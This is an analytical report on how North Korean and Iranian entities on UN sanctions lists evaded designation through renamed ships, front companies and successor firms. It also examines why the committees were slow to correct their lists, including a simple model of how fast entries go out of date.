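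North Korea's deputy ambassador to the UN denied any link between the ship and OMM, according to The Japan Times' *North Korea slams Mexico ship seizure, threatens action* (2015). King's College London's *North Korean ship still being detained in Mexico* reports that his government maintained the transport ministry directed the ship. That was a weak defence, since OMM was part of the ministry. Ri admitted to the panel that he had helped to operate the ship, but said that he did not represent OMM and had not known about the sanctions.

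The crew went home in 2015. According to The Maritime Executive, Mexico took possession of the *Mu Du Bong* as an abandoned ship in April 2016, in place of unpaid dock fees and other costs, and sent it for scrap. OMM lost the ship because Mexico kept it on the basis of the UN's evidence, but Mexico had the opportunity only because the ship had hit a reef.

### Was it evasion?

The panel described the changes to the fleet as "likely" a strategy to escape asset freezes, but other explanations are possible because OMM and its sister companies had been reshuffling their ships for years. From 1999, after two reports of illegal cargo, four of these companies gradually took over Korea Tonghae Shipping's fleet and exchanged roles as owner, manager and operator. In October 2006, the month of North Korea's first nuclear test and the first UN sanctions, several ships changed their registrations at once.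 From 2008, the roles moved step by step to OMM.

Shipowners all over the world also set up single-ship companies for ordinary commercial reasons. If a ship causes an accident or runs up debts, creditors can pursue that ship's company but usually cannot seize the owner's other ships. OMM benefited from this protection. The panel heard from creditors who had pursued OMM for money and could not easily make claims against ships whose registered owners owed them nothing. Some of these creditors focused on Panama because so many ships have to pass through it.

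The listing is by far the simplest explanation for the events of 2014, and "likely" seems, if anything, too cautious. Every ship that could still sail got a new name within about nine weeks of the listing, and OMM's own name disappeared from the records. Limiting liability doesn't explain these changes very well, because a shipowner doesn't need to rename a ship to do that. The ships also already had single-ship companies as owners, so replacing Hwanggumsan Shipping with Huichon Shipping added no obvious protection against future claims. It might have helped to escape old creditors, but that would have been just as useful in 2013.

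Who controlled the ships afterwards is less certain. The panel wrote that OMM had dissolved "in name only", but most of its detailed evidence from after the listing concerns the *Mu Du Bong*, which had not changed hands. For the rest of the fleet, the panel relied mainly on the timing and pattern of the transfers. Haejin and Yongjin gave addresses in the same Pyongyang neighbourhood as OMM, which suggests a link but proves little. The transport ministry might have taken the ships away from OMM and given them to new managers, much as the arms trade moved from KOMID to Green Pine. In that case, Haejin and Yongjin would be OMM's successors, and their ships would no longer be "controlled by OMM".

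The panel read the resolutions as also freezing the assets of anyone who helped OMM evade sanctions. On that reading, the freeze applied to the ships no matter who was giving the orders, although a port official would still have had to detain them under names that were not on any list.

### The Council lists the ships

A year later, the UN Panel of Experts concluded that OMM was still operating through ships under foreign flags and by re-registering names and companies. In February 2016, Louis Charbonneau of Reuters reported that the panel had counted 15 OMM ships in its annual review, one more than before. Nine were in service, and 14 had changed their registration. OMM was also renting its crews to foreign ships. The panel found that the transport ministry had controlled OMM both before and after the listing.

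On 2 March 2016, after North Korea's fourth nuclear test, the Council adopted resolution 2270. An annex listed 31 ships, with their IMO numbers, as economic resources that OMM controlled or operated, which put them under the asset freeze. A port could now check a ship's IMO number against the list instead of having to work out who was behind Haejin or Huichon Shipping.

The annex also included ships outside the 2014 fleet, among them the *Petrel 1* and the *Blue Nouvelle*, which had sailed under the flag of Kiribati. Their registered owner was a company in the British Virgin Islands with a Hong Kong contact address, so a search for North Korean ships by flag or owner would have missed both. The panel had noticed that Ri, the agent in Bangkok, called himself chartering manager of a Petrel Shipping company in a visa application.

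Nine of the 31 ships soon came off the list. On 21 March 2016, less than three weeks after the resolution, the committee decided that OMM did not control or operate four of them (United Nations, 2016). China had asked for their removal. Its ambassador, Liu Jieyi, said of the listing in an interview with Reuters, "if you make a mistake, then you correct the mistake." American and other Western officials said they had vetted the ships carefully. A US official said in the same Reuters report that the committee agreed after China obtained written promises that the ships would stop using North Korean crews (Fortune, 2016). The Maritime Executive's *Security Council Lifts Sanctions on Five Ships* reported that five more came off in December after similar assurances.

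The promises suggest that at least some of the nine ships had used North Korean crews, but they do not prove that OMM controlled the ships, because hiring a crew from a company does not put it in charge. If the crews were the main evidence, China had a reasonable case. But the Western officials may instead have had better evidence and accepted a deal because the committee works by consensus. Either way, the owners got their ships removed from the list by giving up a service that OMM sold, so OMM probably lost some business because of the listing, even where the listing may have been wrong.

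Listing the ships had much more effect than listing the company. The UN Panel of Experts (2017) wrote that governments, by blocking these ships, "successfully prevented their access to foreign ports". Two years earlier, the panel had been unable to name a single port that had frozen any of them. But tracking records showed several of the ships still calling at Russian and Japanese ports without any disguise, according to The Maritime Executive's *North Korean Ships Continue to Flout Sanctions*.

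Renaming a ship was no longer enough to evade the sanctions list. Of the 13 ships that OMM had renamed in 2014, 11 were still listed in June 2017, and seven of those had a third name by then. The committee's list gave each ship's IMO number with its successive names, so a port could identify the *Song Phyong 7* as the former *Hwang Gum San 2* in a minute or two.

### Hiding and forging the number

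North Korean ships now had a reason to conceal their IMO numbers. Merchant ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), which ports and tracking services use to follow them. The Maritime Executive reported that eight of the listed ships tried to disguise themselves, in some cases by omitting the IMO number from these broadcasts and from their papers. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, warned that North Korean ships had also painted over their names and IMO numbers and replaced them with others.

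Repainting a ship changes only the name and number it displays. An inspector can still compare its length, hull shape, deck layout and engine with the records for that number. **Identity laundering** is an attempt to defeat this check too. The owner has a shipyard alter the vessel to pass as a different one, obtains a new IMO number for it by fraud and registers it under another flag. *Unmasked Brief* (2021), by C4ADS, an American research group that studies illicit networks, calls the result a "shell identity". The number is in the register, but the ship it describes does not exist. Another suspect ship can then broadcast the vessel's old identity.

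The UN Panel of Experts reported in September 2021 that ships and the companies behind them were evading sanctions in increasingly sophisticated ways. According to Lloyd's List's *UN calls for more robust monitoring of subterfuge shipping*, several ships that delivered unreported oil to North Korea had laundered their identities. Earlier reports had placed the shipyard work in Indonesia, Thailand and China. Because these ships carried oil, they were not the freighters that OMM renamed in 2014. The panel recommended that flag registries demand detailed, up-to-date photographs of every ship and publish lists of the ships they had removed.

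Such fraud has continued. Lloyd's List found that the *Macho Queen*, a very large oil tanker that the United States sanctioned in August 2025, later carried Iranian crude under a scrapped ship's IMO number. A stolen number should be fairly easy to spot because the IMO system never reassigns a scrapped ship's number, but someone has to check whether the original ship still exists.

Laundering a ship's identity takes much longer and costs more than changing its name, and most operators did not need to do it. Lloyd's List counted only 14 ships under sanctions among the 57 in the panel's 2021 report. The other 43 could have displayed their real IMO numbers without matching any entry on a sanctions list.

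## How did listed Iranian companies and ships change their names and owners?

Iran's national shipping line renamed most of its fleet between 2008 and 2010 and passed much of its business to companies with other names. Iran's listed missile and centrifuge makers seem to have kept their names and bought foreign parts through unlisted trading companies. Most of the evidence comes from the 1737 Committee's panel of experts, which began work in November 2010 and depended heavily on what governments chose to tell it. In several cases the panel could not establish that the goods were meant for a listed company.

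### The shipping line that the Council did not list

The United States listed Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Lines (IRISL) in September 2008 and the European Union did so in July 2010, but the Security Council never did. In resolution 1929, of 9 June 2010, the Council froze the assets of only three companies that IRISL controlled or that acted for it: Irano Hind Shipping Company, IRISL Benelux and South Shipping Line Iran. The resolution required governments to make their companies exercise "vigilance" when dealing with IRISL itself. In the summer of 2010, an American bank therefore had to block a payment to IRISL, while a bank in a country that applied only UN sanctions could make the payment after some checks.

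According to the UN Panel of Experts' *Final Report* (2011) on Iran, governments told the panel that IRISL had renamed about 76 of its 123 ships between late 2008 and mid-2010. IRISL replaced many Farsi names with English ones and repainted some of the ships. The Council had not yet listed any IRISL company, so a UN listing cannot explain the renaming. The American listing of IRISL is the most likely cause, though in March 2008 the Council had also asked governments to inspect suspicious cargo on IRISL's ships.

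Iranian ships had begun to change flags even earlier. The tonnage under Iran's flag fell by nearly 43 per cent during 2007, and by January 2010 almost 94 per cent of Iranian-controlled tonnage was on foreign registers, mainly Malta's. One government suggested to the panel that Malta's good reputation for safety made random inspections less likely. The change of flags is weaker evidence of evasion than the change of names, because any shipowner might want fewer inspections and the figures cover all Iranian shipping, not just IRISL.

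IRISL, the world's 23rd-largest container line in 2007, also transferred its container services to Hafez Darya Shipping Lines (HDSL) in 2009. By April 2011, HDSL ranked 22nd and IRISL had dropped out of the top 100. HDSL could hardly have built up a fleet of that size in two years, so it was almost certainly IRISL's container business under a new name. Sapid Shipping took over IRISL's bulk and general cargo.

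It is harder to establish who controlled HDSL and the ships' new owners. The UN Panel of Experts wrote that IRISL was still operating ships it had transferred on paper to front companies, and that it was believed to have created more than 100 secretly linked companies. Some of the evidence came from newspaper reports linking the shell companies to senior IRISL managers. The panel also found it unusual that some of these companies owned only one to three ships. Single-ship companies are weak evidence on their own, but the simultaneous changes of name and flag make an ordinary commercial explanation less plausible.

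Even proof that IRISL ran HDSL would not have brought HDSL under the UN asset freeze, because HDSL had taken over from a company whose assets the Council had not frozen. In 2011 the panel recommended that the Council collect more information on HDSL and Sapid with a view to listing them, but the Council listed neither.

### A request to report new names

In paragraph 20 of Resolution 1929, the Security Council asked governments to tell the 1737 Committee about any transfer of IRISL's ships or business to other companies that might be meant to evade sanctions, "including renaming or re-registering" ships. It made the same request about the cargo division of Iran Air, the national airline, and asked the committee to make the information widely available.

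The request came after IRISL had renamed most of the fleet, and it was not binding. It may still have had more effect than the later request about North Korean ships, since governments did give the panel the figures on renamed ships. But a port or bank would have had little UN information to check a ship against. The panel found in 2011 that no single public source tracked IRISL's ships and companies. Some governments had compiled their own lists, and some identified ships by their permanent IMO numbers, a practice the panel recommended to all states.

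### Irano Hind's tankers

Irano Hind, a joint venture between IRISL and India's state shipping company, is the best-documented of the three companies the Council listed. Its ships were still operating two years after the listing, according to the UN Panel of Experts' *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2012). In July 2012 its shareholders publicly confirmed that they would dissolve the company, but its ships stayed in service.

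The UN *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2013) traced three Irano Hind oil tankers. Two of them, the *Amin 2* and *Tour 2*, got a new registered owner, which soon ceased to exist. A company affiliated with Irano Hind remained their real owner, and they sailed repeatedly between Iran and Syria. They ran into trouble only after they lost their flags. One government said they then had difficulty getting through the Suez Canal, and the *Amin 2* was left with no option but to fly the Iranian flag.

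The third tanker, the *Volga*, went to an owner with no apparent link to Irano Hind. It then started sailing the same route between Iran and Syria, without the other two ships' difficulties. The asset freeze still applied to the *Volga* if the new owner was a front for Irano Hind, but not if the sale was genuine. Outsiders could not tell which was true, because the ship's movements would look the same either way.

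Nearly five years after the listing, nobody seemed to have frozen Irano Hind's assets, according to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2015). The *Amin 2* and the *Tour 2* were taking crude oil to Syria more often than before. Three other ships were idle, and the company was in financial difficulty. A bank that had lent it money before the listing demanded repayment, and in October 2014 the Chinese authorities auctioned the company's bulk carrier *Sinin*.

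The *Sinin* became the *Miami Pride*, and its new registered owner was Matrix Treasure International, a company in the British Virgin Islands. The panel did not know who was behind the company, and noted that governments ought to report such a change under paragraph 20. The change was probably not evasion, because a creditor had forced the sale. But forced sales and evasion can look much alike on paper, since both can leave a ship with a new name and an offshore company as owner.

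In 2013, the panel concluded that sanctions on shipping companies would work better if they also covered individual ships and kept them off flag registers. It suggested that the committee publish a sheet with the IMO numbers of Irano Hind's ships. The Council listed North Korean ships by IMO number three years later.

### Buyers for the missile and nuclear programmes

Few of the companies that made Iran's missiles and centrifuges could hide by changing their names, because foreign governments already knew about their large factories. But they could keep their names off orders to foreign suppliers. The table lists the main companies that the panel or governments linked to these manufacturers.

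| Listed entity | Unlisted company | Goods or activity | Source of the link | UN listing of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahid Bagheri Industrial Group, missiles | Pooya, later Kimia, and six others | Vacuum pumps, valves, flame detectors | German authorities | None |
| Shahid Hemmat Industrial Group, missiles | Daryabar, a freight forwarder | Signal cables | An unnamed government | None |
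| Kalaye Electric, centrifuges | Iranian Simatec | Process control equipment | Several governments; the panel identified the recipient | None |
| Farayand Technique, centrifuges | TESA | Centrifuge assembly | The panel's research, after governments named TESA | None |
| Modern Industries Technique, heavy water reactor | Pentane Chemistry Industries | Valves | An order that the panel obtained | None, although the panel recommended it |

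The clearest case of a front that changed its name involves Shahid Bagheri Industrial Group (SBIG), a maker of solid-fuel missiles that the Council listed in December 2006. According to the German authorities, a German citizen of Iranian background, whom the panel calls Dr. B, tried several times in 2012 and 2013 to buy goods for SBIG. His company ordered them in Germany or elsewhere and exported them to another company he owned in the United Arab Emirates. The goods then went to a front company in Tehran, which called itself first Pooya Commercial & Engineering and later Kimia Trading. German investigators identified six more Tehran fronts, including Aban Commercial & Industrial Group and Saba Machinery, and concluded that all of them worked only for SBIG.

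None of the goods was on an international control list. They included polystyrene and magnetic valves, which many ordinary factories use. Germany treated the exports as illegal because the real customer was a listed company, so the case depended on proving that Pooya and Kimia were buying for SBIG. The UN Panel of Experts published Germany's conclusion and the eight names but not the evidence. By mid-2015, Dr. B's appeal was pending, Germany had not reported the case to the committee, and none of the names was on the UN list.

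The Council had known about some earlier cover names. Resolution 1929 listed Tiz Pars as a cover name for Shahid Hemmat Industrial Group, which makes liquid-fuel missiles. According to the resolution, Tiz Pars tried to buy a laser welding and cutting machine for the group in 2007. The evidence in a later case was much weaker. A government that the panel calls State X confiscated 14 rolls of cable on their way to Iran, reportedly for Shahid Hemmat. The shipping papers named Daryabar, a freight forwarder in Tehran, as the recipient. The cables were an ordinary industrial type for carrying data signals, and the panel could not establish a violation. Forwarders routinely receive other companies' goods, so the papers do not show whether Daryabar was a front or an ordinary forwarder.

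### Kalaye Electric and the centrifuge companies

State X also confiscated two parcels reportedly meant for Kalaye Electric, a centrifuge company on the list since December 2006. Suppliers abroad had sent both by express parcel service to individuals in Tehran. The first contained parts of a programmable controller and related equipment, which could help run a set of centrifuges but also many kinds of factory. The UN Panel of Experts found that the recipient was a manager or director of the Iranian Simatec Development Company, which several governments said bought goods for Kalaye.

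The second parcel held 200 steel bellows, flexible metal parts that can seal a valve. The recipient shared an address with another company, Eyvaz Technic, which several governments associated with Iran's enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow. The panel could not conclude in either case that there had been a violation. It had connected the parcels to two companies, but its only evidence connecting those companies to the nuclear programme was what the governments had told it.

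The Iran Centrifuge Technology Company, known as TESA, took over the work of Farayand Technique, which the Council had listed in 2006, and reportedly ran a centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz. Green Pine was a similar successor in North Korea's arms trade, but TESA's legal position was clearer. The panel described TESA as a subsidiary of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, which is itself on the list, so the asset freeze should have applied to TESA too.

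Governments told the panel they were unsure what "owned or controlled" and "acting on their behalf" meant in the freeze. The panel wrote in 2013 that this uncertainty let Iran move purchases to unlisted companies. It asked the committee for guidance. In April 2015, the British government told the panel about an active nuclear procurement network associated with both TESA and Kalaye, too late for the panel to investigate before finishing its report.

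### Valves for the Arak reactor

The panel had much better evidence on Pentane Chemistry Industries. Between 2007 and 2011, Iranian buyers ordered 1,767 valves for the heavy water reactor under construction at Arak. The reactor's designer and builder, Modern Industries Technique Company, was on the UN list from June 2010. The panel obtained a document this company had addressed to Pentane, giving detailed specifications for the valves. The document shows the listed company telling the front what to buy. The panel lacked this kind of evidence for Simatec and Daryabar.

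The valve order was originally meant for German manufacturers. When German export officials began to look more closely, the Iranian agent had some of the valves made in another country. Other front companies and false statements about the final customer also helped disguise the purchase. About 1,163 valves reportedly reached Modern Industries Technique.

An earlier case had also involved Pentane. In December 2010, South Korean officials at Seoul's airport held three crates of phosphor bronze mesh that were on their way from China to Turkey. The mesh was suitable for distilling water, and the panel thought Iran could use it to make heavy water. Investigators in the three countries found that the real recipient was an Iranian and traced him to Pentane. A single Iranian had run the front company involved. In 2013 the panel recommended that the committee list Pentane, but the committee did not.

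### Arms under old names and new ones

Some listed Iranian organisations did not hide their names. In 2009 inspectors in Malta opened containers from the *Hansa India*, a German-flagged ship that IRISL had chartered, and found barrels with about 12 million bullet casings for Syria. The barrels carried the Farsi name of the Defence Industries Organisation, a state arms manufacturer that the Council had listed almost three years earlier. IRISL's name was still on the sides of the containers. In resolution 1929 the Council also listed some of the manufacturer's subsidiaries, including Amin Industrial Complex, which had tried to buy temperature controllers.

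Other arms shipments went out under the name of Behineh Trading, a Tehran company. According to the Israeli authorities, it was a front for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that controls Iran's missiles, and was responsible for the weapons that Israel found on the *Francop* in November 2009. In 2010 Behineh sent 13 containers with about 240 tonnes of ammunition to Nigeria, declared as building material. Someone had painted new identification letters over the old ones on the containers. But Behineh used its own name on the shipping papers, so the panel could connect it with both cargoes.

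In 2011 the panel recommended that the committee list Behineh and two Iranians involved in the Nigerian shipment, and the committee acted on the case. According to the United Nations, the committee's chair told the Council that it had added two individuals and one entity to the list by June 2012.

The committee also listed the cargo airline Yas Air, formerly Pars Air, in December 2012. In March 2011, Turkish officials had found rifles, machine guns and mortar shells on one of its planes, in crates declared as car parts. An aviation database showed that two of the airline's four aircraft had come from the Revolutionary Guards. The panel inspected the weapons in November 2011 and found that the shipment violated the arms embargo. In both cases, the committee could rely on seized weapons and a named shipper, which was more evidence than it had for most of the purchasing companies.

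### Borrowed banks

Listed Iranian banks could have unlisted ones act for them. Some governments told the panel that after the Council listed Bank Sepah in March 2007, its accounts moved to two large existing banks, Bank Melli and Bank Mellat. Post Bank of Iran handled other business for Sepah on behalf of the defence industries. This resembles how Amroggang worked alongside Tanchon in North Korea, except that Melli and Mellat could hide Sepah's transactions among millions of ordinary ones.

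One government described to the panel how a payment for the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran had worked. A front company passed the organisation's order to the supplier. A second front company started the payment through Bank Sepah, which sent the money to an Iranian food company. The food company then used an unlisted Iranian bank to send it through a bank in one foreign country to a bank in another. The two listed entities, the organisation and Bank Sepah, were unlikely to be named on the final transfer. The panel had no independent proof that anyone had used such methods to pay for prohibited goods.

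### How the Iranian record differs from North Korea's

Private traders had a larger part in Iran's purchases than in North Korea's. North Korea relied on its own officials and a small group of long-serving representatives, while Iran often turned to emigrants and dual nationals who already had businesses abroad or could start one. In Sweden, a naturalised citizen of Iranian origin with no engineering training set up a company called Petroinstrument to buy equipment for Iranian customers. Two Swedish banks noticed suspicious transactions in late 2010 and early 2011. When the authorities seized 18 valves and searched the man's home, they found several types of blank certificates for declaring a product's final user. The panel never learned who the customer in Iran was, so it could not connect the case to any listed company.

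This made Iran's networks harder to follow. The North Korea panel found many companies by searching registers for people it already knew, but a private dealer who sets up a company for one order may never appear again. Iran also had much more legitimate trade in which to hide purchases, about $130 billion a year when the panel began. State ownership gives investigators a starting point in North Korea, but it is little help in tracing a private company that buys for a missile factory one month and an oil refinery the next.

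The Iran panel also made fewer discoveries of its own. It inspected seized goods, photographed weapons and checked whether a valve or a roll of mesh was suitable for nuclear work. The panel learned a lot about the goods this way, but not necessarily who had ordered them. It did match some names and addresses, such as those of a Malaysian company that shipped aluminium to Iran in July 2012 and had the same name and address as a front company in an American criminal case. But the German list of SBIG fronts, the British warning about TESA and the suspicions about Kalaye's parcels all came from governments. The North Korea panel relied on governments too, but it published more of the contracts, company records and signatures that connected one firm to another.

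Some of this difference may exist because not all of the Iran panel's findings were published. The full reports on its investigations for 2012 and 2013 were in a confidential annex that only Council members could see. Governments outside the Council had also asked about getting the panel's 2011 report, which counted IRISL's renamed ships, because they thought it would help them apply the sanctions. The panel may have known considerably more about some of the front companies than was published.

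The number of reported cases was small and depended on politics. The committee received 11 reports of seizures and other incidents in the year to mid-2013. Then nuclear negotiations advanced, and the UN Panel of Experts' *Final Report of Panel of Experts on Iran* (2014) said the prospect of a deal had "dramatically shifted" the context of its work. In the following year the committee received no new reports. The panel suggested that Iran might have been buying less, or that governments might have kept quiet to protect the talks. Some governments told the panel that Iran's methods had hardly changed, but gave no evidence. The lack of new front companies in the last report is therefore very weak evidence that Iran had stopped using them.

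## How quickly does a designation list go out of date, and why?

A designation list can start to go out of date within days. Ocean Maritime Management (OMM) renamed its first ships four days after the 1718 Committee listed the company, and some North Korean companies already had unlisted names on the day they were listed. Where the dates are known, those names took between seven months and almost seven years to reach the UN list, and others never reached it. The committees need consensus to change an entry and depend on others for information, and neither has a panel of experts any more.

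### Two delays

**Time to reappear** runs from a party's listing to its first documented activity under an unlisted name. **Time to correct** runs from the use of a new name to its addition to the list. If a party was already using the other name before it was listed, the table counts time to correct from the day of the listing, since no freeze applied before then.

| Listed party | Listed | Other name and first known use | Name on the UN list | Time to reappear | Time to correct |
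|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMM's 13 renamed ships | 28 July 2014 (OMM) | New names, 1 August to 1 October 2014 | 2 March 2016, for at least 11 ships | 4 to 65 days | 17 to 19 months |
| KOMID | April 2009 | Green Pine, a successor, in business by 2003 | 2 May 2012 | None | 3 years |
| Ryonha | January 2013 | Millim, September 2010 | August 2013 | None | 7 months |
| Namchongang | 16 July 2009 | Namhung, 2005 | 2 March 2016 | None | 6 years 7 months |
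| Namchongang | 16 July 2009 | Taeryonggang, August 2013 | 5 June 2017 at the latest | As above | Up to 3 years 10 months |
| Green Pine | 2 May 2012 | National Resources Development and Investment Corporation, date unknown | 5 June 2017 | Unknown | Up to 5 years 1 month |
| North Korea's defence ministry | 22 December 2017 | Ministry of National Defence, date unknown | 7 March 2024 | Unknown | Up to 6 years 2 months |

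The UN Security Council's *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Amends Two Entries on Its Sanctions List* (2017) contains the amended entries for Green Pine and Namchongang. Green Pine had eight aliases in 2012 and ten after this amendment. One of the two new ones was Saeng Pil Trading Corporation.

The ships' dates are the most precise, because the International Maritime Organization (IMO) records each change. On 10 December 2014, 135 days after OMM's listing, all 13 ships had new owners and managers as well as new names, but OMM had finished renaming them by 1 October. A company that takes a new name after its listing may use it long before the first documented use, in which case the list took longer to correct than it appears.

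In 2015 the UN Panel of Experts wrote that listed entities "pre-emptively adopt new aliases" to evade asset freezes. That may be true of Millim, whose Beijing office opened 28 months before Ryonha's listing. It is unlikely to be true of Namhung, whose Beijing office dates from the year before the first UN sanctions on North Korea, or of Green Pine, whose Beijing office is even older. North Korean trading companies seem to have adopted extra names for other reasons too, and those names became useful once sanctions began.

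KOMID's case differs from the others because the name in its entry stayed correct throughout. The list lacked the second company that had taken over much of the arms trade, so checking the name in KOMID's entry in 2011 would not have revealed the gap.

A list entry can go out of date even when the entity has nothing to hide, as happened with North Korea's defence ministry. The Council listed it in 2017 as the Ministry of the People's Armed Forces, and the committee replaced that name in 2024 (UN Security Council, *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry on Its Sanctions List*, 2024). The announcement doesn't say when the ministry was renamed, so the entry was out of date for at most six years, assuming the Council listed it under the name the ministry had at the time. The committee also updated the name of North Korea's space agency in April 2024 (UN Security Council, announcement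 of 15 April 2024). Nobody has much reason to oppose such a change, but the entry stays wrong until somebody proposes an amendment and all 15 committee members accept it.

Some national and local lists included names that the UN list lacked. The Isle of Man Government's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea sanctions*, a notice apparently from January 2012, covered Green Pine four months before the UN listed it. The notice gave three aliases for the company (General Precious Metal Complex, Myong Dae Company and Twin Dragon Trading) that were still missing from the UN entry in June 2017.

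The table leaves out names like these because they have no correction date. Two years after Ryonha's listing, the panel was still asking the committee to add another alias, Huichon Ryonha General Machine Factory, and Millim's name in Chinese characters.

### A model of a list that falls behind

A simple model shows how the speed of change and the speed of correction combine. It is only an illustration. Suppose that each entry is either current or outdated, that current entries go out of date at rate *a*, and that the committee corrects outdated ones at rate *b*. If *C* is the share of entries that are current, then

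d*C*/d*t* = *b*(1 − *C*) − *aC*.

In the long run the two flows balance, and *C* = *b*/(*a* + *b*). If a name changes every four months on average, *a* is 3 per year. If a correction takes three years on average, *b* is 1/3 per year. The long-run share of entries that are current is then (1/3)/(3 + 1/3), or 10 per cent. If a list were perfect on its first day, half of its entries would be outdated after about three months, and 73 per cent after six.

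OMM's ships changed hands within 135 days, or roughly four months, while the listings of KOMID and Green Pine were three years apart. Neither interval is a good average for how quickly a list goes out of date. OMM had an unusually strong reason to rename everything at once in 2014, and there is no sign that it kept up that pace.

The ships' later history gives a more realistic rate. Of the 11 renamed ships that were still listed in June 2017, seven had changed their names again, and four had kept their 2014 names for about 32 months. If names change at a constant rate, the share of ships that keep their names for 32 months is e^(−32*a*), with *a* now measured per month. Setting this equal to 4/11 gives about 0.032 changes a month, or one every 32 months. Companies probably change their names less often than these ships did, so the table below also includes one change every ten years. The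 table takes its correction times from the cases of Millim, the first renamed ships and Green Pine.

| Average time between changes | Corrected after 7 months | After 19 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 36% current | 17% | 10% |
| 32 months | 82% | 63% | 47% |
| 10 years | 94% | 86% | 77% |

The 10 per cent figure is therefore close to a worst case. Even a slow committee could keep most entries up to date for companies that rarely change their names.

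The model assumes that all entries behave alike, that the rates never change, and that one correction brings an entry fully up to date however many names the company has used in the meantime. But some companies change names often and others never do, and the committee tends to amend entries in batches. The model also leaves out successor companies, so KOMID's entry would count as current even while Green Pine was doing KOMID's business.

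The documented cases are a biased sample. Investigators report only the changes they notice, so successful disguises are missing and names look more stable than they are. But nobody writes a report about a listed company that has kept the same name and address for 15 years, which has the opposite effect. The bias in correction times is easier to judge, because an average over completed corrections leaves out every name still waiting to be corrected, so the real average must be longer.

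### Ten years without corrections

A list goes out of date when nobody corrects it, as the restored Iran list shows. In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback, the procedure in resolution 2231 for restoring the earlier UN sanctions on Iran. It took effect on 28 September, and 43 people and 78 entities returned to the list with the entries they had before July 2015. The Council did not have to vote to restore these entries, and nobody revised them.

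The newest listing on the UN Security Council's restored list dates from December 2012, and the newest amendment from 17 December 2014. Of the first 77 entity entries, 66 have no recorded amendment.

At least five of the 43 people were dead before the list came back:

- Qasem Soleimani, commander of the Revolutionary Guards' Quds Force, killed by an American drone strike in January 2020
- Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a nuclear scientist, assassinated in November 2020
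- Mohammad Hejazi, a Revolutionary Guards general, who died in April 2021
- Mohammad Reza Zahedi, another Guards general, killed by an Israeli strike in Damascus in April 2024
- Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani, a nuclear scientist, killed by an Israeli strike in June 2025

Fakhrizadeh's entry still records that international nuclear inspectors have asked to interview him and that Iran has refused.

Three other people are listed with jobs they had left. Yahya Rahim Safavi appears as commander of the Revolutionary Guards, a post he gave up in 2007. Ali Akbar Ahmadian is listed as chief of the Guards' joint staff, with the note "Position changed." Mohammad Eslami appears as head of a defence training institute, although he became head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran in 2021. Two more entries list passports with expiry dates, one in 2005, a year before the committee's list existed, and the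 other in 2019. In total, at least ten of the 43 people have demonstrably outdated information in their entries.

The true number is almost certainly higher. The list has passport numbers for 16 people, and the only two passports with printed dates were each valid for five years. If the other 14 people's passports were also valid for five years, every passport on the list had expired by the end of 2019.

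The entries for 15 people, including Eslami, have neither a date of birth nor a passport number. A bank trying to tell whether a customer called Mohammad Eslami is the listed man has little to check except the job in the entry, which is wrong.

Other errors in the list predate its neglect. Two members of the Quds Force, Azim Aghajani and Ali Akbar Tabatabaei, are listed with the same two passport numbers. The committee may not have known which passport belonged to whom. The entry for Fajr Industrial Group gives "Instrumentation Factory Plant" as its former name, and another company's entry gives "Instrumentation Factories Plant" as an alias. The two names may refer to the same factory.

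Company entries are harder to prove outdated because most contain so little that could change. The names of the large state organisations, such as the Atomic Energy Organization, are probably still correct. The bigger problem is that companies are missing from the list. The container line HDSL, the valve buyer Pentane and the missile-parts buyer Kimia Trading were all in the Iran panel's reports before 2016, but none of them is on the restored list. The list also includes no companies that Iran has set up since then.

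National lists reproduced the outdated entries. In March 2026, the Swiss list still described Ahmadian as chief of the joint staff and another general, Mohammad Baqer Zolqadr, as deputy interior minister, according to SECO (2026), Switzerland's economic affairs office. In April, Switzerland removed several Iranians it had added four months earlier, including a former deputy head of the Atomic Energy Organization. SECO recorded the removals in its list of changes for that month but gave no reason there. Neither the former deputy head nor Hoseyn Faqihian, whom Switzerland removed at the same time, was on the UN list.

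In April 2026 China and Russia apparently opposed a US request to update the UN entries, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Both governments hold that the UN sanctions on Iran ended for good in October 2025, so in their view there is no list to update.

### Why corrections take so long

About 70 per cent of the delay in listing OMM's ships came after the committee had the information it needed. The first ships changed names on 1 August 2014. The UN Panel of Experts gave the committee its report, with a table of every ship's old name, new name and IMO number, 171 days later, on 19 January 2015. The Council listed the ships 408 days after that.

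North Korea's fourth nuclear test, in January 2016, ended the wait. Earlier listings had also followed North Korean launches. The committee listed KOMID in April 2009 and Green Pine in May 2012, each within three weeks of a rocket launch, and the Council listed Ryonha after a third launch, in December 2012. Green Pine's three-year delay may therefore reflect North Korea's launch schedule more than the time anybody needed to identify the company. Launches and tests stop prompting updates when members disagree on how to respond, as in May 2022, when China and Russia vetoed new sanctions after a series of North Korean missile launches.

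#### Consensus and evidence

Amending an entry requires the same consensus as adding one, and in the North Korea committee a single member can delay a proposal for up to nine months. OMM renamed its ships in about a quarter of that time.

But a list can be kept current under a consensus rule. The European Union's 27 governments must also agree unanimously on sanctions, yet in one 2024 regulation the EU decided to update the entries for 21 people and four entities on its own North Korea lists, and copied in one change from the UN committee. The EU's members mostly want the same thing from their sanctions and review the lists regularly, while the Security Council's permanent members disagree about whether the sanctions should exist.

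Members can also have good reasons to wait for more evidence. If KORTEC was a separate dealer, recording it as an alias of Ryonha, as the panel wanted, would have frozen an unrelated company's property. The nine ships removed from the list in 2016 give some idea of the risk. A quicker committee would probably make more such mistakes, and it would need a quick way to undo them.

#### Recommendations without a listing

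The panels' recommendations had very mixed results, but some led to listings. The Iran panel recommended listing Behineh Trading in 2011, and it was on the list by April 2012. The North Korea panel recommended listing Mansudae in early 2017, and the Council did so that August. The panel's 2017 report also identified "National Resources" as a name used by Green Pine, and the committee added it within months. OMM was listed because the panel and several governments had recommended it.

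The UN never listed HDSL, Sapid or Pentane. The obstacle for HDSL was probably political, since the Council had chosen not to list the shipping line whose containers HDSL took over. Pentane's omission is harder to explain, because the evidence against it was about as strong as in any of the Iranian cases. The public record does not show who objected, or whether any government proposed Pentane to the committee.

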